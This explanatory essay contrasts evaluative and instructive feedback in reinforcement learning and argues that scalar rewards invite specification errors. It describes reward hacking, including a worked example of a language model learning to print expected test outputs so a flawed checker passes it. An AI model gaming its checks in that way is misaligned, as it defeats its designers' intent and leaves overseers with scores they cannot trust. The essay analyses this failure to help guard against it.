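# Evaluative and instructive feedback in reinforcement learning, and why scalar rewards invite specification errors

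## Being told the answer and being given a score

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner, or agent) improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving numerical scores for the results. Supervised learning, the more common branch, works from examples that include the correct answer. This is instructive feedback, which gives the learner the correct action. Reinforcement learning uses evaluative feedback, which measures how good the learner's action was without identifying the best action.

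Instructive feedback requires someone who knows the correct answers. Evaluative feedback requires only a rule for scoring attempts, so designers can use it even for tasks that nobody can perform well. However, a mistake in the scoring rule may appear in the learned behaviour.

### Two kinds of feedback

In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) consider the use of evaluation instead of instruction to be the most important feature distinguishing reinforcement learning from other types of learning. They define purely evaluative feedback as depending entirely on the learner's action, and purely instructive feedback as independent of it. Suppose a learner faces four levers and the third pays best. The instructive feedback is "third lever", whichever lever the learner pulled. The evaluative feedback is the payout of the lever it pulled, say 2 coins for the first.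 The learner can't tell from that payout whether the first lever is the best of the four or the worst, so it has to try the others. Sutton and Barto say this is why evaluative feedback creates a need for active exploration.

Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrate evaluative feedback with a mobile phone user looking for reception in an unfamiliar place. The caller walks around watching the signal indicator, or keeps asking whether the other person can hear, and stops where reception is adequate or at least the best available. Each reading measures the signal where the caller is standing, but doesn't show where the best spot is or which way to move next. In a supervised version, the caller would be told the best spot in each of a set of example neighbourhoods.

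The caller chooses a location x, observes the reward R(x), and wants to find the location x* where R is largest. The natural measure of failure is regret, L(x) = R(x*) − R(x), which is the reward lost by choosing x instead of x*. But the caller can't use regret to find x*, because computing it requires already knowing x*.

The search is difficult because being the best spot is a relative property. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory recognises the entry on sight, because the name is an intrinsic property of the entry. A caller who finds four bars cannot tell whether that is the strongest signal in the valley or the weakest without visiting other spots, including worse ones. Barto and Dietterich treat this as a point of logic, so a cleverer search procedure would not avoid it. The process is learning as well as search because the caller remembers the spot that worked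 and goes straight back to it next time.

### Basic terms

In supervised learning, the learner receives pairs (x, y), where x comes from a fixed distribution D(x) and y is the correct output for x. It looks for a function h that minimizes the expected loss over that distribution, where the loss measures the mismatch between h(x) and y.

Barto's survey article *Reinforcement Learning*, which shares its title with the textbook, gives the usual definitions. At each time step the learner observes the state of its environment and takes an action. Its policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. The reward arrives one step later and can be any single number that evaluates behaviour, such as a mark for reaching a goal, a penalty for failure, a running measure of energy use, or a weighted sum of several criteria. The return is the total that the learner tries to maximise,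 most often the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ (at least 0 and less than 1) gives later rewards less weight.

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of such a task. Each action influences both the reward and the next state, and the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. A bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, is the special case with a single state, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among k levers with unknown average rewards.

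The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each action or outcome during training. The true reward is the reward function that would express exactly what the designer wants, and in most applications nobody has written it down. The proxy reward is the function the designer trains with instead. Reward misspecification is a difference between the proxy and true rewards that can change which behaviour scores best. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward but leaves the true reward unchanged or lowers it. For example, a designer who wants a clean room might give a robot a point for each piece of litter it picks up. The robot would be hacking this proxy if it learned to empty its bin onto the floor and pick up the same litter again.

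Two kinds of reward are common in training language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. For the first, people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. For the second, an automatic checker tests each answer, for instance by running code against test cases or comparing a final figure with the known solution, and the reward is a pass or a fail.

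### History of the distinction

The idea of learning from a score predates the computer. The psychologist Edward Thorndike stated it in 1911 as the "law of effect". When an animal responds to the same situation in several ways, the responses that bring satisfaction become more firmly tied to the situation and more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the tie, and greater satisfaction or discomfort changes it more. Satisfaction in this sense is purely evaluative, because it comes in degrees and gives no information about better responses the animal did not try.

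Computer scientists took up the idea early. As Sutton and Barto recount, Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system" in 1948. When the machine had no settled action, it would choose one at random and record the choice provisionally. A pain stimulus would cancel the provisional entries, and a pleasure stimulus would make them permanent. Marvin Minsky's doctoral dissertation had included an analog learning machine of this general type, and in 1961 he drew attention to what he called the credit-assignment problem, which is how a learner should distribute credit for a result among the decisions that led to it. A win at chess may follow from forty moves, and the final result does not show which of them won the game and which nearly lost it. A teacher who supplied the right move at every turn would remove most of the problem.

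Researchers have used both instructive and evaluative feedback to teach machines to keep a pole upright on a movable cart. In 1964, Widrow and Smith relied on a teacher who could already balance the pole. In 1968, Michie and Chambers gave their program BOXES only a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track, so the program had to learn how to balance the pole from its failures.

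Genuine trial-and-error learning like that of BOXES was rare in the 1960s and 1970s, partly because many researchers believed they were already studying it. Barto (2019) traces this confusion through several early projects in *Reinforcement Learning*, a retrospective on forty years of work in the field. In 1954 Farley and Clark simulated a neural network that learned from rewards, but their 1955 paper dealt only with recognising patterns and generalising to new ones, which does not require rewards. Two other early neural networks, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron and Widrow and Hoff's ADALINE, were often described in terms of reward and punishment, but both learned by correcting their outputs against known answers. Widrow and Hoff even likened their method to a boss who looks for a better worker by trial and error.

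Much of the confusion between error correction and trial-and-error learning comes from the word "error." In machine learning, an error is a mismatch between the output a system produced and the output it should have produced, whereas in "trial and error" it is only a disappointing result, and there may be no desired output to compare it with. Barto suggests that "evaluation" or "test" would have been a better word. A network that adjusts its weights after each error does not choose among actions based on their consequences, but it is easy to mistake this for trial-and-error learning because the network appears to be trying things out.

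Widrow later studied learning from a score. In *Punish/Reward*, Widrow, Gupta and Maitra (1973) trained a simple adaptive unit to play blackjack from wins and losses alone. Their procedure treated the unit's decisions as the desired responses after a win, and the opposite decisions as the desired responses after a loss. The unit started with no information about the game or even its object, and came close to the performance of the optimal strategy. They named the method "learning with a critic", in contrast to "learning with a teacher". Reinforcement learning researchers still use "critic" for the source of an evaluation.

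The distinction took its present form in work that began in the late 1970s at the University of Massachusetts, where Andrew Barto and then Richard Sutton joined a project to assess a hypothesis of Harry Klopf's. Klopf, a physiologist, held that individual neurons are hedonists that work to increase a local analogue of pleasure and reduce a local analogue of pain. The group reviewed the earlier literature and found that machine learning researchers had largely dropped the kind of learning Klopf had in mind. Sutton and Barto date their appreciation of the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning to their 1981 assessment of Klopf's ideas. Much of their early work with colleagues, published from 1981 to 1985, went into showing that the two were different.

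### A loss is also a single number

An obvious objection to the definition is that supervised learning also produces a single number, the loss, which the learner tries to reduce. In classification the loss is usually 0 for a correct output and 1 for an incorrect one, which looks much like a pass-or-fail reward. It is then unclear why the loss should count as instruction and the reward as evaluation.

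To compute a supervised loss, the training procedure must already have the correct answer, and it can also use that answer to work out how to change the output. If a program outputs 3 when the correct output is 5, the squared loss is (5 − 3)² = 4. Because the procedure has the 5 and the formula, it can calculate that a slightly higher output would reduce the loss, so it raises the output. A learner that received only a penalty of 4 would have no information about whether to raise or lower its output. It would have to try another output and compare the penalties.

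The gap between the two kinds of feedback widens when a learner has more than one output. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, observes that an evaluative signal is sometimes the magnitude of an error vector without its direction. If the error has components 3 and −4, its magnitude is 5. A learner that receives the vector can correct both outputs at once. A learner that receives only the 5 can conclude at most that the right answer lies somewhere on a circle of radius 5 around its attempt, and only if it knows that the score is a distance. The same gap appears in classification. In Barto and Dietterich's example of recognizing 95 printable characters, a bare "wrong" rules out one character, while the correct label rules out 94.

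So the number of digits in the signal does not determine whether feedback is evaluative or instructive. Feedback is evaluative if the learner receives only the verdict, even when the critic used a known answer to reach it, because the learner is in the same position as if no answer key existed. Barto allows that a critic may arrive at a reward by comparing the action with a desired one, and automatic checkers for mathematics problems often do this.

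Unlike instruction, a reward can come from a source that does not know the right answer. A film critic can pan a film without any idea of what a better version would look like. The source of the reward need not observe the learner's actions either. In another of Barto's examples, an observer can judge a reaching movement without knowing the nerve signals that produced it. The 2019 retrospective counts this as a key strength of reinforcement learning, since people who cannot play master-level chess or run a national power grid can still recognise a won game or a blackout. It also means that a reward function can be used for a long time without anyone comparing the behaviour it favours with the behaviour the designer wanted.

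Supervised learning aims to match a standard, and a loss of zero on an example means that the learner has matched it. Reinforcement learning aims to maximize a reward whose maximum is usually unknown. A reward of 7 is excellent if the maximum is 7 but poor if the maximum is 100.

These differences hold between the pure forms of evaluative and instructive feedback. Demonstrations, preferences and written critiques mix the two in various proportions, and Barto and Dietterich concede that researchers do not fully agree on the boundaries and that modern algorithms can blur them. But the test for instructive feedback still works reasonably well in hard cases. It is whether the learner receives, regardless of what it did, the correct action or something from which it can compute the correction.

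### Why conversion works in only one direction

If the two kinds of task differed only in presentation, each could be converted into the other. Converting any supervised task into a reinforcement learning task is easy. The designer hides the answers and defines the reward as the negative of the loss. Barto and Dietterich remark that it is unclear why anyone would want to do this, since the resulting problem is harder.

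In general, a reinforcement learning problem cannot be converted into a supervised one, for two reasons. First, the goals differ. A supervised learner has to reproduce an unknown function across the whole distribution of inputs, so common inputs count for more than rare ones, while the reinforcement learner in the phone example only has to find the maximum, however rare or isolated it is. Second, the phone example has no fixed distribution of inputs, because the caller decides where to stand and therefore which data to collect.

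A learner could still try to get around this by collecting pairs (x, R(x)), fitting a function h to them by supervised learning, and then looking for the maximum of h. This can work, but the error that supervised learning minimises does not measure whether h peaks in the right place. Suppose three locations have true rewards of 5, 6 and 9. Estimates of 50, 60 and 90 are very inaccurate but still identify the third location as the best. Estimates of 5, 6 and 5.9 are exact for the first two locations and have a far smaller average error, but they identify the second location as the best. Barto and Dietterich describe attempts to enforce the correct peak directly by constraining h to rank every pair of training points in the same order as R, but they point out that the resulting optimisation problem is no longer equivalent to supervised learning.

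In tasks that involve a sequence of decisions, a learner's mistakes also affect the situations it faces next. For example, a program can learn to steer a car from recordings that pair an expert driver's positions on the road with the expert's steering actions. This is a form of supervised learning called behavioural cloning. The recordings contain only positions that a good driver gets into. If the program makes one mistake while its right wheels are on the edge of the road, and they leave the tarmac, it has no example to follow and may well crash. Barto and Dietterich stress that a program could be 99.99% correct on the expert's positions and still suffer arbitrarily bad outcomes from a single mistake. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, receives a large negative reward for crashing and can learn to keep away from the edge. It may even surpass the experts it could have copied, as happened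 in backgammon, where experts changed how they played certain positions after studying the policy of the program TD-Gammon.

Barto and Dietterich conclude from the steering case that supervised learning cannot solve the problem even with a perfect teacher, which seems slightly too strong. The trouble comes from the fixed set of recordings. A teacher who sat in the car and gave the right steering action in every position the program reached, including those off the road, would supply the missing examples, and the feedback would still be instructive. ALVINN, an early self-driving system, went some way toward this by generating artificial examples of a car far out of position. The case does show that instruction has to cover the situations the learner gets itself into, and that providing it there can be difficult or impossible.

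A score can be converted into a label in one narrow case. MIT's *Reinforcement learning* (2019), a chapter of course notes, sets out the conditions: there are only two possible actions and two possible rewards, each situation is independent of earlier situations and actions, and the reward depends only on the present situation and action. A good reward then shows that the action was correct, and a bad reward shows that the other action was. Widrow and colleagues used this inference for blackjack, although the outcome of a hand also depends on the cards, so a sound decision can lose.

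Chance of that kind can make the inference wrong. Suppose two levers pay out 10% and 20% of the time. A learner credits the lever it pulled after each success, credits the other lever after each failure, and always pulls the lever with more credit. While it pulls the better lever, 80% of the pulls fail and add credit to the worse one, so it soon switches. It then fails 90% of the time and switches back. In the long run it pulls the better lever only about 57% of the time. If the levers instead pay out 80% and 90% of the time, whichever lever gets ahead early keeps collecting credit, and the learner can settle on the worse one permanently. A learner that kept trying both levers and compared their average payouts would find the better one in either case.

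## What a learner can extract from a score

Comparing average payouts works for two levers because the learner can pull each one many times. A language model choosing a reply has far more options than it could try, so the usual training methods skip the table of averages and adjust the probabilities of the options directly. We can then compare labels and scores exactly, because both change the same probabilities.

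### The step from a label and the step from a score

Suppose the learner attaches a number z_a, known as a logit, to each action a, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

π_a = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Raising one logit makes its action more likely and the others less likely. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing.

With instructive feedback, a teacher names the correct action y, and training raises log π_y. The slope of log π_y is 1 − π_y with respect to the correct logit and −π_a with respect to the logit of any other action a. If e_y stands for the list with a 1 in position y and a 0 everywhere else, the whole step, up to a learning rate, is

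e_y − π

With evaluative feedback, training raises the expected reward J = Σ_a π_a r_a, where r_a is the reward for action a. The learner cannot compute the slope of J directly, because it doesn't know the rewards of actions it has not tried. A policy gradient method therefore samples an action b from the policy, observes r_b, and takes the step r_b(e_b − π). In effect the learner treats its own action as the label and lets the reward set the size of the step. Averaging over all the actions it might have sampled gives the expected change in the logit of a:

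π_a r_a − π_a Σ_b π_b r_b = π_a(r_a − J)

Sutton and Barto show that this average equals the slope of J, so the method increases J on average, although any single step may decrease it.

Now let the reward be 1 for the correct action y and 0 for everything else. The expected reward J is then just π_y, and the expected step becomes

π_y(e_y − π)

The average update from the score has the same direction as the supervised step, but its length is scaled by π_y, the learner's probability of trying the correct action. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is correct. The label moves the logits by −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9, while the score moves them by −0.07, −0.02 and +0.09 on average. The learner takes the full supervised step in the 10% of attempts where it tries the correct action, and the policy doesn't change in the other 90%, where the reward is zero. If the correct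 action had a probability of one in a million, the learner would need a million attempts on average to find it.

The two kinds of feedback also differ when several answers are correct. Suppose two replies both earn 1, one with probability 0.30 and the other with 0.03, and all others earn 0. Then the expected score J is 0.33, and the expected steps for the two correct replies are 0.201 and 0.020. The first reply was already ten times as likely, and its expected step is ten times as large. A teacher could train the learner on the rarer reply directly, but a score alone tends to strengthen whichever correct reply the learner already favored.

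### Exploration

Because of the factor π_y, the expected step is zero if the learner never tries the correct action, however large the reward for that action. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so the learner explores somewhat without a separate exploration rule, but this exploration declines as the policy concentrates on one action.

Sutton and Barto measured how much reward a learner loses by exploring too little, using 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten levers each and noisy rewards. A greedy learner, which always pulled the lever with the best average so far, found the best lever in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first pulls of the best lever gave low rewards and it never tried that lever again. Across all the problems, it averaged a reward of about 1 per pull, compared with a best possible average of about 1.55. Another learner chose at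 random on 10% of its pulls and usually found the best lever, but it could never pull that lever more than 91% of the time, because most of its random pulls landed on other levers. Cutting the random share to 1% wastes fewer pulls in the long run but makes the search for the best lever slower.

The same greedy rule works well when the feedback covers every lever. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) considers a learner that sees after each round what every lever would have paid. If the payouts come from fixed distributions, the learner can choose the lever with the best average so far and doesn't need to explore. An unlucky first pull does no lasting harm, because the learner keeps seeing that lever's payouts even when it pulls another.

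### Baselines

Learning from raw rewards is also noisy. Suppose two levers always give rewards of 4 and 5, and the learner pulls each half the time. Pulling the first lever changes its own logit by +2 and the other's by −2. Pulling the second changes the first lever's logit by −2.5 and its own by +2.5. The average changes, −0.25 for the first lever and +0.25 for the second, correctly favour the second, but half of the learner's steps strengthen the worse lever.

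The remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an average of recent rewards. With a baseline of 4.5, pulling the first lever gives −0.5 × (0.5, −0.5), and pulling the second gives +0.5 × (−0.5, 0.5). Both equal (−0.25, +0.25), so every step now equals the average step. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average step, because the probabilities sum to one and the extra terms cancel. It only changes how much individual steps vary. In the ten-lever test, Sutton and Barto raised the average payouts by 4 and found that learning became much worse without a baseline but was unaffected with one.

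In reward design, only differences between rewards matter. Training makes a reply that scores 0.90 less likely if the policy's average score is 0.95.

Trainers of language models often sample a group of replies to the same prompt and use the group's mean score as the baseline. If every reply in the group fails, or every reply passes, each score equals the mean and the group produces no update. The pass rate, the share of attempts that earn the reward, therefore determines how many groups contribute to training. With groups of 32 and a pass rate of 1%, about 72% of groups contain no success and so produce no update.

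### Credit assignment

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and the probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the policy gradient step for a reply is a sum of steps for its tokens, all multiplied by the same reward. If a solution includes a pointless detour but still reaches the right answer, training makes the detour more likely along with the rest of the solution. Only training on many samples corrects this. Solutions with the detour succeed no more often than solutions without it, so the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely roughly cancel.

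*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a failed test shows that a program is wrong but not where or why, so a reward based on tests filters finished programs instead of guiding the model toward correct intermediate steps.

A learner may need many more attempts when feedback covers only the whole answer. Someone guessing a six-digit code may need a million attempts if told only whether the whole code is right or wrong. If the lock confirmed each digit separately, 60 would be plenty.

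In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyze a simplified language model in which only the final layer learns and each prompt has one correct reply. The reply has N tokens, each with k possible values, and a margin γ measures how clearly the correct token stands out from the alternatives. They prove that a learner that sees the correct replies makes about 1/γ² mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner told only whether the whole reply is correct can make about k^N/γ² mistakes, and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. This second figure grows exponentially with the length of the reply, which barely affects the first.

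Pre-training makes it feasible to train a language model from verdicts. Before reinforcement learning, developers train the model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, and the resulting base model may already give the correct reply with some probability α. The number of verdicts needed then grows roughly as 1/α instead of k^N, the number of possible N-token replies with a vocabulary of k tokens. At α = 1%, the task is manageable. For prompts where the base model does little better than random guessing, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that policy gradient methods may still need a number of verdicts exponential in N. In their simulations, the average chance of a correct reply on such prompts stayed at about zero when the model received one reward for the whole reply, but rose when each token received its own verdict.

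A learner can need far fewer attempts when the score is a total than when it is all-or-nothing. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study a learner that works from a fixed record of past attempts, each H steps long and marked only with a noisy total score. To come within ε of the best policy, it needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the requirement by 16. They trace one factor of H to the missing step-by-step rewards. Their hardest case has two actions and fully predictable consequences, so the difficulty comes from compressing many rewards into one number. If an attempt counts only when every step succeeds, however, any learner of this kind may need on the order of 2^H attempts, or about a billion for 30 steps.

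### Four replies and a flawed checker

So far the reward has matched what the designer wanted. Now suppose a model is learning to write a short program, and an automatic checker gives 1 point for passing the tests plus a bonus of 0.05 for very fast programs. The model has four possible replies. Reply A is a correct program that runs at ordinary speed. Replies B and C are wrong and fail the tests. Reply D prints the expected outputs without solving the problem, so it passes and gets the bonus.

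| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Expected logit step from the score | Logit step from the label A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 1 | +0.207 | +0.70 |
| B (wrong) | 0.40 | 0 | −0.124 | −0.40 |
| C (wrong) | 0.29 | 0 | −0.090 | −0.29 |
| D (fools the checker) | 0.01 | 1.05 | +0.007 | −0.01 |

The expected reward is 0.30 × 1 + 0.01 × 1.05 = 0.3105, and each step in the fourth column is the reply's probability times the gap between its reward and 0.3105. The logit of A rises 28 times as fast as that of D. A designer watching this run would see the checker's scores go up and, on reading the replies, would see more correct programs. If the model samples replies in groups of eight, 92% of the groups contain no D, and the flawed checker gives those groups the same rewards a perfect checker would.

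Yet the policy with the highest expected reward always gives D, because D earns 1.05 and A earns 1. As B and C become less likely, the average reward rises toward 1. Once they are gone, any remaining probability on D puts the average slightly above 1, so A, the correct program, scores below average. At 99% A and 1% D, the expected steps are −0.0005 for A and +0.0005 for D.

Those steps are about 400 times smaller than A's first step, so a training run could easily end long before D takes over. A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a reference policy, can keep D rare even at the optimum. Searching harder over the same scores makes D more common. Someone who drew 100 replies from the original model and kept the highest-scoring one would get D 63% of the time.

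Early training thus depends mostly on which replies the model already favours. If A and D swapped starting probabilities, the first expected steps would be about +0.218 for D and +0.007 for A, and the model would learn to cheat from the start, even though the rewards and the optimum would be unchanged. Good behaviour early in training is therefore weak evidence that the reward function is right.

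When each logit can move freely, training on the label A always lowers the logit for D, because the step for D is −π_D, which is negative whatever the current policy. The process ends with A. Nobody has to decide what D is worth, whereas a scoring rule has to assign a number to every reply the model might produce, including replies the designer never thought of.

### Regret with and without full feedback

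Total regret over T rounds of choosing among K actions is one measure of the gap between the two kinds of feedback. Full feedback reveals after each round what every action would have earned, so it is in effect instructive. For this case, Slivkins analyses Hedge, which keeps a weight for each action, shrinks the weights of actions that would have earned less, and chooses actions at random in proportion to their weights. Its total regret grows no faster than √(T log K), even if an adversary sets the rewards. When the learner sees only the result of its own action, the best achievable rate is about √(KT).

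A simpler problem shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose 1,024 experts answer a yes-or-no question each day, and one of them is never wrong. A learner can follow the majority of the experts who have made no mistakes so far. Each time that majority is wrong, the learner eliminates at least half of the remaining experts, so it makes at most 10 mistakes, which is the base-2 logarithm of 1,024. Suppose instead that only one of 1,024 levers gives a reward. Each failed pull eliminates only one lever, so the learner may fail 1,023 times before it can be sure which lever is the right one.

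For 1,000 actions and a million rounds, the two regret rates are about 2,600 and 32,000, ignoring constant factors, which is a factor of 12. With ten actions, the factor is only about 2. These figures assume that the actions are unrelated, so trying one gives no information about another. But a language model's replies overlap heavily, and training on one reply also changes the probabilities of many similar ones. The number of possible replies therefore overstates how hard it is to learn from scores in practice.

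### Bits per attempt

Information theory gives another measure. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt passes with probability p, its result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 at a pass rate of 50%. At 10% it is 0.47, and at 1% it is about 0.08, because the learner could have predicted the failure. Results are just as uninformative near 100%.

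A label gives a learner more information when the learner thought the correct answer was less likely. If the learner gave that answer probability p, the label supplies −log₂ p bits, which is 6.6 bits when p is 1%. A model guessing the next token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would get 16.6 bits from being told the correct token, but an average of only about 0.0002 bits from being told whether its guess was right.

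On average, the correct label carries at least as much information as a verdict, because anyone who has the label can work out the verdict. The formulas seem to favour the verdict at pass rates above 50%. At 90%, they give 0.47 bits for a verdict and only 0.15 for the label, but the 0.47 is an average over both possible results, while the 0.15 covers only the case in which the learner's favourite turned out to be right. If the probabilities of the four replies above were the learner's actual beliefs about which one was correct, the label would be worth 1.63 bits on average, a verdict on A 0.88, and a verdict on D 0.08.

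Long replies widen the gap in information per token between pre-training and reinforcement learning, since a modern model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single score. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that pre-training provides about 3 bits per token once it is well under way, while reinforcement learning provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens on reasoning problems that take more than 10,000 tokens to answer. For software tasks that need a million tokens or more, the figure falls below 1 bit per million.

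The essay presents these numbers as upper limits, since a model may learn less than the signal contains. Partial credit could raise the limit above 1 bit per attempt, though it probably wouldn't add much usable information. Bits also differ in value, since much of the text on the internet is hardly worth predicting. The author guesses that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the tasks developers select and less of the unplanned breadth that came with pre-training.

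### How little a model has to store

If scores carry so little information, a model should need very little room to store what it learns from them. *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, tested this with low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. The rank sets how thin they are, and the smallest possible rank is 1.

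In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on mathematics problems with a policy gradient method and a reward for correct answers. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak performance as training all the weights. But in supervised training on larger datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind full training at a point that depended on their rank, apparently because they ran out of capacity.

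Thinking Machines had expected this result based on a count of bits. The model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which gives at most 320,000 bits at 1 bit per attempt. The rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times that number, and each parameter can hold more than one bit. The same calculation gives about 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model trained on 5.3 million attempts. The true totals are probably lower, since an attempt yields a full bit only at a pass rate of 50%. The experiment is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it, because a small adapter might also suffice for another reason, such as the task needing only a slight change to the model.

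Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the adapter much further, to 13 numbers (26 bytes) shared across all layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning on a set of school-level word problems raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

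Several details make the result less surprising. In a second set of experiments, which used harder training problems, the paper reports that the same model started at 88% accuracy on the same word problems and reached 92% after training 13 numbers. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore reflect how the first experiment prompted or scored the untrained model. The average over six mathematics tests still rose from 40% to 50%, which is harder to explain this way. Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed far larger adapters, and all the tasks were mathematical. The researchers suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly learned a change of style, such as writing longer solutions.

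### Why a few bits can go a long way

The run that produced the 91% figure used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so its rewards carried at most 90,000 bits. Pre-training supplies that many bits in about 30,000 tokens, and no one expects a model to gain 15 points in arithmetic from that much text. Counting bits alone therefore underestimates how much a model can improve through reinforcement learning.

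The most likely explanation is that the bits concern different things. Pre-training rewards the model for predicting every token, including names, turns of phrase and the wording of hasty comments. Very little of that bears on whether the model can solve a given problem, while a verdict on the answer bears only on that. Morris and colleagues make a similar argument about worked solutions. A demonstration contains useful steps and incidental wording, and nothing marks which is which, so a model learning from it has to store both. With scores, features that matter to success correlate with the reward while incidental ones do not, and new samples make the difference clearer. However, their supervised runs used solutions that the model had not written, so the comparison changes more than the type of feedback.

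This would also explain why the same methods were so slow when the learner started from nothing. A program learning a video game from random play has to work out from the score alone what the objects on the screen are, how to control them and how to win. A strong language model already has most of the equivalent knowledge. Reinforcement learning then has to select among things the model can already do occasionally, and a few bits of relevant feedback can be enough for that, though they would be far too few to teach it English from scratch. The 1/α result supports this explanation, because the number of attempts needed to learn from verdicts depends on how often the base model already succeeds.

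This explanation assumes that the reward is correctly specified. A verdict shows whether the checker accepted the reply, which is information about the task only insofar as the checker is right. In the four-reply example, a well-aimed signal would point to D. A low bit rate offers little protection against a flawed checker. Singling out a reply that starts with a probability of 1% takes only 6.6 bits, and a run supplies tens of thousands of bits, so the model can learn to exploit a flaw that appears in about one of every hundred attempts.

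More attempts would not help the learner distinguish the two passing replies, A and D, in the way the designer wants. If the checker gave each exactly 1 point, the scores would not distinguish them at all, and the starting probabilities would determine which one came to dominate. With the bonus, the scores differ but rank the wrong reply higher, and more attempts only make that ranking clearer.

The bit count measures how much information passes from the checker to the learner in each attempt. It doesn't measure how hard it is to write a good reward function, or how many bits are needed to specify a safe one. A checker built from thousands of careful judgments returns a single pass or fail, and so does a checker with one careless rule. The count does limit how much of the model's behaviour the reward could have determined. At most 320,000 bits of reward went into a model with 8 billion parameters,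 so nearly everything that model does, including in situations its reward never covered, must come from its earlier training or from side effects of the update.

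## The argument that scores invite specification errors

In the example of the four replies, a misplaced bonus of 0.05 was enough to make a fraudulent program the best-scoring one. The general argument that learning from scores exposes mistakes of this kind has four premises:

1. When the learner receives only a score, the designer's intent reaches it through the reward function alone.
2. The learner chooses what to try, so the reward function has to be right about behaviour that nobody examined.
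3. Maximising the score favours options whose score is too high.
4. The score does not reveal that it is wrong.

The conclusion is that a reinforcement learner learns to exploit mistakes that would be harmless in a fixed dataset. The premises fit a learner that starts with no prior training and trains for a long time, but each needs some qualification for current systems.

### The reward function as the only channel

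In the policy gradient step r_b(e_b − π), the learner supplies both the action b and the policy π, so the designer's wishes can enter only through the number r_b. A program that learns a video game from random play learns about those wishes almost only from the reward. A language model also learns about them from its pre-training text, which is full of people describing what they want and complaining about what they got, and from its prompt, which usually states the task in words. So although the reward is the only channel for the designer's wishes in the update, it is not the model's only source of information about them. If the reward conflicts with what the model learned earlier, preserving the earlier behaviour requires a KL penalty or stopping training early.

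Designers also tend to put more into a reward than they intend. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often combine a person's terminal goals, which are ends in themselves, with instrumental goals, which are only means. Suppose a warehouse manager rewards a robot for delivering parcels and adds a small reward for keeping its battery charged, because it can't deliver anything with a flat battery. The robot may earn the most reward by staying on the charger. Recordings of a skilled operator driving the robot would reflect the same belief about batteries, but only as a habit of recharging at sensible times.

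### Behaviour nobody examined

A reinforcement learner selects its own inputs, as Barto and Dietterich stress, so a mistake in its feedback can spread. If a reward function scores 1% of a model's initial replies too highly, training can raise the frequency of those replies to nearly 100%. By comparison, a model that perfectly reproduces a dataset with 1% wrong labels is wrong 1% of the time.

Wrong labels can also do damage. Barto and Dietterich mention labels from a human judge who makes occasional errors. Random errors of this kind largely cancel out over many examples, but systematic ones don't. If a labeller marks every sarcastic review as positive, the model will learn to do the same. In a fixed dataset, though, the damage stays roughly in proportion to the share of cases the teacher got wrong.

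Even that limit fails when decisions come in sequence. A car that learned to steer from an expert's recordings has no example to follow once it leaves the road. Small error rates also add up over many decisions. A program that is correct 99.99% of the time and makes ten steering decisions a second averages 3.6 mistakes an hour. If the mistakes are independent, its chance of getting through an hour without one is under 3%.

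Still, nothing in the training pushes the car toward the verge. It drifts there because of errors in copying the expert, and these become rarer as the copy becomes more accurate. With a faulty reward, however, a better learner finds the fault sooner and exploits it more consistently. Trial and error teaches a reinforcement learner to keep away from the edge of the road, but it also teaches the learner to exploit unusual cases where the reward function gives high scores to unintended behavior.

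Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested something close to the claim about fixed datasets. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a record of past attempts and their rewards, without letting the learner try anything new. The researchers trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, replacing the true rewards in standard benchmark datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward as fast as possible without falling. On several datasets for this task, policies trained on the wrong rewards hopped well and stayed upright longer than the policies that had collected the data. A few beat policies trained on the true reward.

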